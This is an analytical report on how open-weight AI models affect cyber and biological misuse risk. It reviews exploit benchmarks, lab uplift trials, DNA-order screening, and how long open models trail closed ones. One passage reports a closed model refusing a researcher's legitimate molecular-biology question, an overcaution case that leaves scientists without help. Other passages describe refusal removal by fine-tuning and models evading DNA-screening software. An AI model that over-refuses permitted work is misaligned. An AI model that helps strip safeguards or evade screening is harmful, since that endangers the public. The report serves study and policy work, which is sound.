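Users can take weeks to install a repair, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program and install an update at an even rate over 60 days. An attacker who needs 45 days to turn the published repair into an exploit will find 250 hospitals still vulnerable. An attacker who needs two days, which the Firefox experiment suggests is now realistic for some software, will find about 967. If the hospitals installed the update evenly over ten days instead, 800 would still be vulnerable after two days, but none after ten. These figures are invented, but they show why faster exploits cause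 trouble even when the software's makers do everything right. Each flaw that a defender's AI finds also leads to another published repair for attackers to study.

In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase over the following months. Such attacks can be cheap. Blanco reports that Anthropic paid $20.40 to have GLM-5.3 write an exploit for one publicly known flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers send out updates faster and keep repairs private until they are ready. Keeping repairs private is awkward for open-source projects, which normally work in public. Closed software is only partly protected, since Anthropic showed that Mythos could reverse-engineer Windows updates. The Epoch researchers do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

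Early public evidence was reassuring. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little sign by 6 October that GLM-5.3 had changed anything. The model had been downloadable for a little over a month by then, and serious intrusions often take longer than that to discover. Lambert inferred that the world would have been more or less fine, though with more incidents, if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview, but he admitted that the real answer would take years to emerge.

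In August, The Batch suggested that alarm over open models might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any task. That was a fair reading of the July results, but a later model, GLM-5.3, achieved it on seven of the same 41 tasks in the Japanese test.

### What the tests leave out

Most simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a route to the goal existed, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. ExploitBench runs Chrome's JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, so an attack that succeeds there may still fail to take over a computer. AISI's newer networks are more realistic, and a model failed in most of its attempts at a simulated small company with ordinary protection, but an attacker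 who isn't worried about being noticed can try again or try another company.

These scores understate what the most serious attackers could do, because in most of the tests the model worked alone. An experienced hacker would choose promising targets, notice when the model was wasting time and take over where it got stuck. Anthropic's expert made a large difference in less than an hour. The failed first run in Japan suggests that novices get less out of the same model, since they may not know what has gone wrong. But someone with more skill can build a good set-up and share it. The Firefox experiment cost over $100,000 to develop but only about $1,000 to repeat. The people who gain most are probably small criminal groups that know how to organise an attack but have never been able to write their own exploits. State hackers can already write exploits, so they gain mainly speed and privacy.

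Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have 753 billion weights, and Saxe estimates that eight Nvidia H200 chips are enough for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill at least 20 such chips. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises Lambert's objection that critics equate downloading the weights with having the computing power and tools to use them. The objection is reasonable for someone with only a laptop, but most attackers would rent the hardware. The Japanese institute estimated the fee for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, or about $17 per task.

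Companies that host open-weight models can monitor the customers who rent them, which could restore some of the observation that Saxe thinks attackers have escaped. But when the Epoch researchers ran their Firefox attacks through several providers, including Z.ai, none intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise they did what real attackers would do. Criminals can also avoid hosting companies. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers.

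All these results concern browsers, individual programs and company networks. Cutting off electricity or closing hospitals across a country for weeks would take many successful break-ins at about the same time, detailed knowledge of specialised equipment, and a way to stop the operators from restoring service by hand. A model that can get into a small company's network for $42 makes the break-ins cheaper, but the published scores provide almost no evidence about the other requirements.

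## Biological weapons: how much a model helps

Biology is the usual example of catastrophic misuse mainly because a contagious disease spreads by itself, so a single release could in principle reach people everywhere. A hacker who wants to paralyse a country has to break into many systems at about the same time. Biological work is also easier to hide than enriching uranium, scientists publish much of the relevant research, and a new vaccine, if one is possible at all, takes months to develop and distribute.

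Past attacks have killed few people. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum's failure shows how hard the work is, even for a well-funded group. But Aum was determined and mainly lacked competence, so it is also the kind of group that a knowledgeable adviser might have helped most.

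### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to get through several stages, and a language model could help more at some than at others.

| Stage | What a model could contribute | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little | Very few people want to kill indiscriminately |
| Knowledge | Explain and organise published science; answer follow-up questions | Some information is hard to find or to interpret |
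| Materials | General advice on what the work requires | Suppliers' checks, licences and cost |
| Laboratory skill | Answer questions while the work is under way | Practice, equipment and time |
| Release | Help with planning | Technical difficulty, and detection by police or health authorities |

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does with a model than with only the other tools available. Measuring it requires a comparison group that has those other tools, usually an internet connection, but no model. Several of the best-known experiments lacked such a group or tested only the knowledge stage.

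### Early exercises

Gopal and colleagues ran the first widely discussed test of an open-weight model in 2023, for a paper on whether publishing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic viruses. They asked hackathon participants to pretend to be bioterrorists and find out how to obtain a dangerous virus, using both the original version of Meta's Llama 2 and a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original usually refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information.

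Critics objected that the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. The information came from published science, so the participants might have found it just as quickly without a model. The exercise was good evidence that people who download Llama 2 can remove its safeguards, but not that removing them gave an attacker anything new.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND compared attack planning with and without language models in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They divided 36 people into 12 teams and gave each team seven weeks to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Experts who judged the plans found no significant difference between the groups, and every plan had serious flaws. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams,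 and teams with the other scored slightly above. With four teams in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the models' refusals hindered participants.

OpenAI published a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and gave the biologists in that half a research version that refused less. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the people who already knew the subject seemed to gain more.

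### Models overtake the experts on paper

The *Virology Capabilities Test*, published in 2025, covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for choosing exactly the correct ones. Expert virologists averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) cites this result as one reason for testing whether novices could use such knowledge in a laboratory.

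Developers were running their own trials by then. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 notably helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards in May 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These trials often had only eight to ten participants. A later one, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, involved 33 biologists with doctorates or similar training. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, but none of their plans was fully workable.

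In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) looked at what novices could do on paper or at a computer if they had more time and a choice of models. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to complex biology, each did longer tasks either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

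The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. On the virology test the novices went from 5% to 28%, ahead of the experts. The exception was a task for which everybody received the key scientific paper in advance, where the models made no significant difference, perhaps because finding the right source was most of the difficulty.

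About 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. All the leading models in the study were closed, so people without scientific training could get this kind of help without downloading anything. But the questions were mostly about general or troubleshooting knowledge, and a provider can tighten its filters in response to such a result.

### The laboratory trial

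None of these participants had to do any physical work. In an early attempt to test whether a model helps with such work, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, some with ChatGPT and some without. The group was too small for a clear result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

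Participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The five tasks used safe materials and together imitated the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

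Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was nowhere near statistical significance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with models reached the stage. In a statistical analysis done afterwards, they combined the tasks and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

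Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted that 12% of novices would finish the lab work without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how easily novices would learn the work and how much the models would help.

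### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Experts write the questions in a written test, so they use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or whether the model's answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks done on a computer, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models.

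Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have commented on what their samples looked like. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

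Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and other researchers from RAND and SecureBio, which studies biological threats, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task they examined began with choosing DNA pieces, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people who had models as requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. In their last attempt, only 29 used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

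If the other 27 had received better advice, more of them might have succeeded. The success rate of 12 in 29 (41%) probably overstates what an average novice could do, since the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they expect a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

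The mid-2025 result is fairly good evidence that a model of that generation would not, by itself, have enabled many novices to do this work in two months. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because the newest models give better answers and people have had another year to learn how to use them. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and may lack only a specific piece of knowledge. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the biologists seemed to gain more than the students, though the difference may have been chance. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each is much closer to being able to do harm.

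GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating laboratory trials every six months and starting to design trials with experts. It also warns that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. An attacker would not have the free, fully stocked laboratory that the participants had, but could work for years instead of weeks, hire help and study at night, which the trial's rules prohibited.

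### The newest open-weight models

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on biology tests, which makes the report one of the broadest recent assessments of models that people can download. The table sets the best of those results beside the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that OpenAI released in June. Those scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI had switched off the model's biology filters for SecureBio's tests.

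| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) | about 60% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) | 68% |

On two of the three tests, the best open-weight models were about level with a leading closed model. They were clearly behind on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. The comparison is rough, because different organisations ran the tests and Reflection AI used only the questions without images. On a fourth test, about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 open-weight models outscored the experts, who got 31%.

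Closed models have not pulled far ahead since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) describes mixed changes in OpenAI's newest model and no distinct jump in biological ability.

Open and closed models differ more in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a set of 398 requests that a model should refuse to the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous requests, while no open-weight model refused even half. Reflection AI later measured higher refusal rates for three open-weight models, with 77% for Muse Glimmer, 65% for Beam and 61% for gpt-oss-120b. The other ten refused 36% or less. These figures are for the models as their developers released them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its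 refusals.

SecureBio argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The argument holds for anyone who knows how to get such an open-weight model, and it gives closed developers a reason to care about what others publish.

Refusals also hinder honest scientists. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher who asked several models about a technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models answered, and an expert colleague scored the best answers at 85%. A single question is weak evidence, and nearly every model SecureBio tested answered nearly all the harmless requests. But laboratories that meet refusals have a good reason to want open weights.

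Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 participants without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and 17 of the 20 got zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, mostly because one Kimi K3 user scored 56.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial could not measure this, because nobody worked without a model for comparison. The zeros do suggest that an afternoon with a current open-weight model doesn't make a typical novice a competent planner. But one of the 20 got much further than the rest, and the average matters less than usual when a single successful user could cause a catastrophe.

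According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's open-weight Code World Model did no better on biology and chemistry than similar open models, so Meta thought its release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. This comparison shows only that the new model adds little to what people can already download, and those existing models could themselves be dangerous.

### Models trained on biological sequences

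Some models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. They predict the next unit of a genetic sequence much as a language model predicts the next word, and scientists use them to study mutations or design new proteins. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are very small and harmless to people, and the team had a great deal of expertise, but the experiment showed that a model can help design a whole working virus.

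Many of these models are public. An index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience put 13 of 57 leading biological tools in its highest category of concern, and eight of the 13 were fully open. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of the 375 biological models it surveyed.

The usual safeguard is to leave dangerous data out of training, as some developers of language models also do. In 2025 the Arc Institute published Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion weights, after excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Its developers reported that the model made poor predictions about those viruses, as intended. EvolutionaryScale similarly removed viruses and listed toxins from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

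Filtering Evo 2's training data did not hold up well against further training. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of the model on viruses that infect humans. It regained some of its missing predictive ability, even for a virus that was not in the new data. The recovered ability was modest, and predicting the effects of mutations is a long way from designing a dangerous virus. But while a shortage of suitable text for retraining may protect a filtered language model, genome models have less of this protection because scientists share genetic sequences in public databases.

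Fine-tuning a DNA model used to require specialist programming skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now run biological models for people who lack those skills, and can help them remove the models' safeguards. Experts could use the same agents to test many more designs. Assessing only the agents or only the biological models would miss the risk from combining them.

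Testing for refusals is not enough to assess a model's risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark on which language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences they produced. Someone still has to make and test any design in a laboratory, where most attempts would probably fail.

### Materials, skill and the screening of DNA orders

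Supporters of open release often reply that an attacker still needs materials and practical skill, and that information was never the main obstacle. They would therefore rather control the supply of synthetic DNA than the supply of AI models.

The argument about skill has become weaker. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks but need years to develop the expert judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to harm require mainly the basic techniques. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living organisms.

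The laboratory trial gives Jia and colleagues some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But doing every step correctly is much harder than learning each technique, and only about 6% of all the participants finished the core tasks, even with the equipment and supplies provided.

The argument about materials is stronger. Many companies make DNA to order, and careful ones compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and it burdens honest researchers very little.

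Screening has serious gaps, however. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but not every supplier is a member. In a test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them, although the orders should have raised an alarm. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the most significant policy development of the period.

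AI may also make screening harder. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some screening software. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening is one of the few areas of biology where defenders can issue something like a software patch.

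Language models are getting better at the same problem. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually found a way past one commercial screening program, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI prepared for release refused the task. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 46% on a similar test in Reflection AI's comparison, and Beam averaged 28% without refusing once. Nobody ordered any DNA in these tests, so they don't show that a real supplier would have been fooled.

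Screening may well matter more than access to models, but models can still matter. Suppose a group has a 40% chance of producing a sound plan, a 10% chance of then getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of carrying out the release. Its overall chance is the product of the four, or 1 in 2,500. A model that doubles its chances at the planning and laboratory stages raises this to 1 in 625. If screening then cuts the chance of getting the materials to 1%, the overall chance falls to 1 in 6,250 with the model, compared with 1 in 25,000 without it.

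These numbers are invented, and real stages are less clearly separate. In this example, good screening more than cancels out the model's help, but only because it stops nine in ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If a model also helps people get past the screening, screening helps less.

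## How fast dangerous abilities spread, and whether one developer's restraint matters

Better DNA screening and faster software updates would reduce the harm a dangerous model could do, but governments and companies need time to introduce them. How much time they have depends partly on the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. For hacking, most estimates made in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

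### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, then counting the days between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

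General ability is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI measured hacking separately. In a study published in July, it gave models 70 short tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst who knew little about security, and the hardest required ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

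Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking, using an index that combines the results of cybersecurity tests (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Among closed models, GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

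In December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, had matched a closed model from June.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. Epoch AI counted back from October, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Counting back from the day of publication instead, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to six months, close to AISI's. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

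The measured lag depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. By contrast, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in general ability for the first part of 2026.

Easy tests can hide a gap in ability between models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and the American models all scored 95% or more, so the tests could hardly distinguish between them. CAISI also has an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%, although Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as close to Opus 4.8 in programming. Unpublished tests are harder to prepare for because developers can't train on the questions.

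Results also depend on how long a model may work. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks when given two hours per task and 130 when given six. But a larger budget doesn't always change how models compare. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models.

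Testers differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's full ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The lag may therefore be shorter than the published figure for an attacker who keeps adjusting the instructions.

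4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a study that compared models by the length of task they could complete instead of by raw scores. With help from ten security professionals, the researchers estimated how long human experts would need for each of 291 tasks, then worked out the length of task that each model completed half the time. For the best models this was 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind. This result is close to AISI's and Epoch AI's, so the estimate of about half a year probably doesn't depend on one peculiar set of tests.

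All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. That would make the technical lead longer, but it wouldn't help a hospital's security staff prepare, because they can't use those private models.

### What a long attack costs to run

Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were also cheaper on the short tasks. On those that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

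DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap partly because it was weaker. In the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even then. But an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If a cheap model has a 2% chance of completing some attack on each run, its chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs is 1 − 0.98^71, or about 76%.

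The 2% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each failure is due to chance. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step all 71 times. AISI could not tell whether the models it tested stalled because they couldn't do a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Repeated attempts would probably help more in the second case. They would help less on a real network, where dozens of failures might alert the staff.

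People with ordinary computers have to wait longer for these abilities. *GLM-5.3*, an article from the German site KIberblick, puts the model's minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics chip holds. But small models improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

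### The preparation window

AISI points out that defenders can use the lag to prepare. The clearest example so far is the time between Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders; OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 22 June | Leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warn that AI could greatly accelerate cyber threats within months |
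| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights appear on Hugging Face |
| Late October | Programmers and security companies disclose an unusual number of critical flaws |

Defenders therefore had four to five months before anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Some experts had expected them to have longer. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

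Some defenders also had less time than others. Fasano and colleagues describe early access to Mythos Preview as a head start, but a hospital without access couldn't benefit until a software maker had fixed a flaw and the hospital had installed the fix. Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were delaying government preparations.

The repair work was still increasing two months after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an "onslaught" of disclosures in October, including a serious flaw in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code. The press reported that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert had seen little sign of trouble at the start of the month. He took the strain as evidence that the system was working, since more people were now trying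 to fix the internet's software. He expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

The disclosures don't measure attacks, and defenders with closed models may have found many of these flaws. But they suggest that four or five months was long enough to find a great many flaws and much too short to repair them. Defenders would need longer in biology, because a country can't develop a vaccine or persuade every DNA supplier to screen its orders in that time. Open-weight models may also trail closed ones by less time in biology, since the best of them already matched a leading closed model on two of SecureBio's three tests.

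### What speeds up the spread

Developers publish many of their methods, and competitors can adopt them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with two open-source tools, slime and SAO, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). SAO speeds up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Z.ai also used AI agents to create the practice environments and programming problems, which automated part of the work of building a better model.

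Starting from an existing model saves even more. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more training, and announced it only two months after GLM-5.2. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT who studies AI policy, thinks the gap is shrinking because so much progress now happens after a model's first release, according to Fast Company Middle East. Another company with enough chips and expertise could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried similar training, so publishing a model that is fairly harmless on the day of release can still help others build a dangerous one sooner.

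Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets developers learn from closed models too. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best answers of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on general tests but was far behind at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from Fable would explain this gap. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone copying Fable's answers would have found few examples of such attacks.

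The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and Moonshot may have put little effort into exploits. Even if the explanation is right, filters would not hold back every competitor for long. GLM-5.3 gained its skill through practice, and Z.ai announced that model less than a month after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

### What slows it down

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leading closed ones. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and has less room for mistakes. Open-weight developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, partly for the reasons above.

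Reports in late November suggested that the handicap was getting worse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was running late.

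Suppose an open-weight developer publishes a model that is two months behind the frontier. If its next release comes six months later, the old model will be eight months behind, and the average lag over the period will be five months. If the next release takes a year, the old model will fall 14 months behind, and the average will be eight. The longer wait would give defenders three more months on average, provided no other developer published a better model in the meantime.

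There are reasons to be cautious about this. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's 12-month figure describes what would happen if it lost all its foreign computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published three weeks before, had a shorter lag than any other model Raschka names. Efforts to stop distillation also fail if even one capable provider doesn't prevent a company from copying its models' answers. Constantin reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began using models from Google and Meta instead.

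### The unilateralist's curse

A single developer can make an ability available to everyone by publishing a model's weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied decisions of this kind in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows. A real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but his decision alone was enough for rabbits to spread across the country.

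Each of these people estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and some of the estimates are too optimistic. The most optimistic person acts, and the others can't prevent it. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or unusually reckless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains a similar problem that economists know from auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much.

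Let *p* be the probability that one developer wrongly decides that a harmful release would be beneficial. If *n* developers decide independently, the probability that all of them avoid this mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one harmful release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose twelve developers each have an independent 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a harmful model. The probability of at least one harmful release is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If one developer promises never to publish, the probability that at least one of the other eleven makes the mistake is still 43%.

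People who favour restraint can point out that twelve fairly careful companies together produce an almost even chance of a harmful release, because one mistake is enough. Supporters of open release can point out that if one company stops publishing altogether, the risk falls by only three percentage points. Its restraint makes a difference only if it would have made the mistake and none of the other eleven would.

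Coordination lowers the risk much more. If all twelve developers reduced their chance of a mistake from 5% to 1%, perhaps by testing each other's models before release, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake would fall to 11%. Each developer's chance would have to be about 0.4% to bring that figure below 5%.

The small effect of one promise is not a good excuse for a developer to publish a dangerous model it already has. The 5% applies to a company before anyone knows what it will build or decide. Once the company has the model, publishing it makes the harmful release certain, while holding it back leaves a 43% chance that somebody else will do it. On these figures, the claim that "others will publish it anyway" would be false more often than true.

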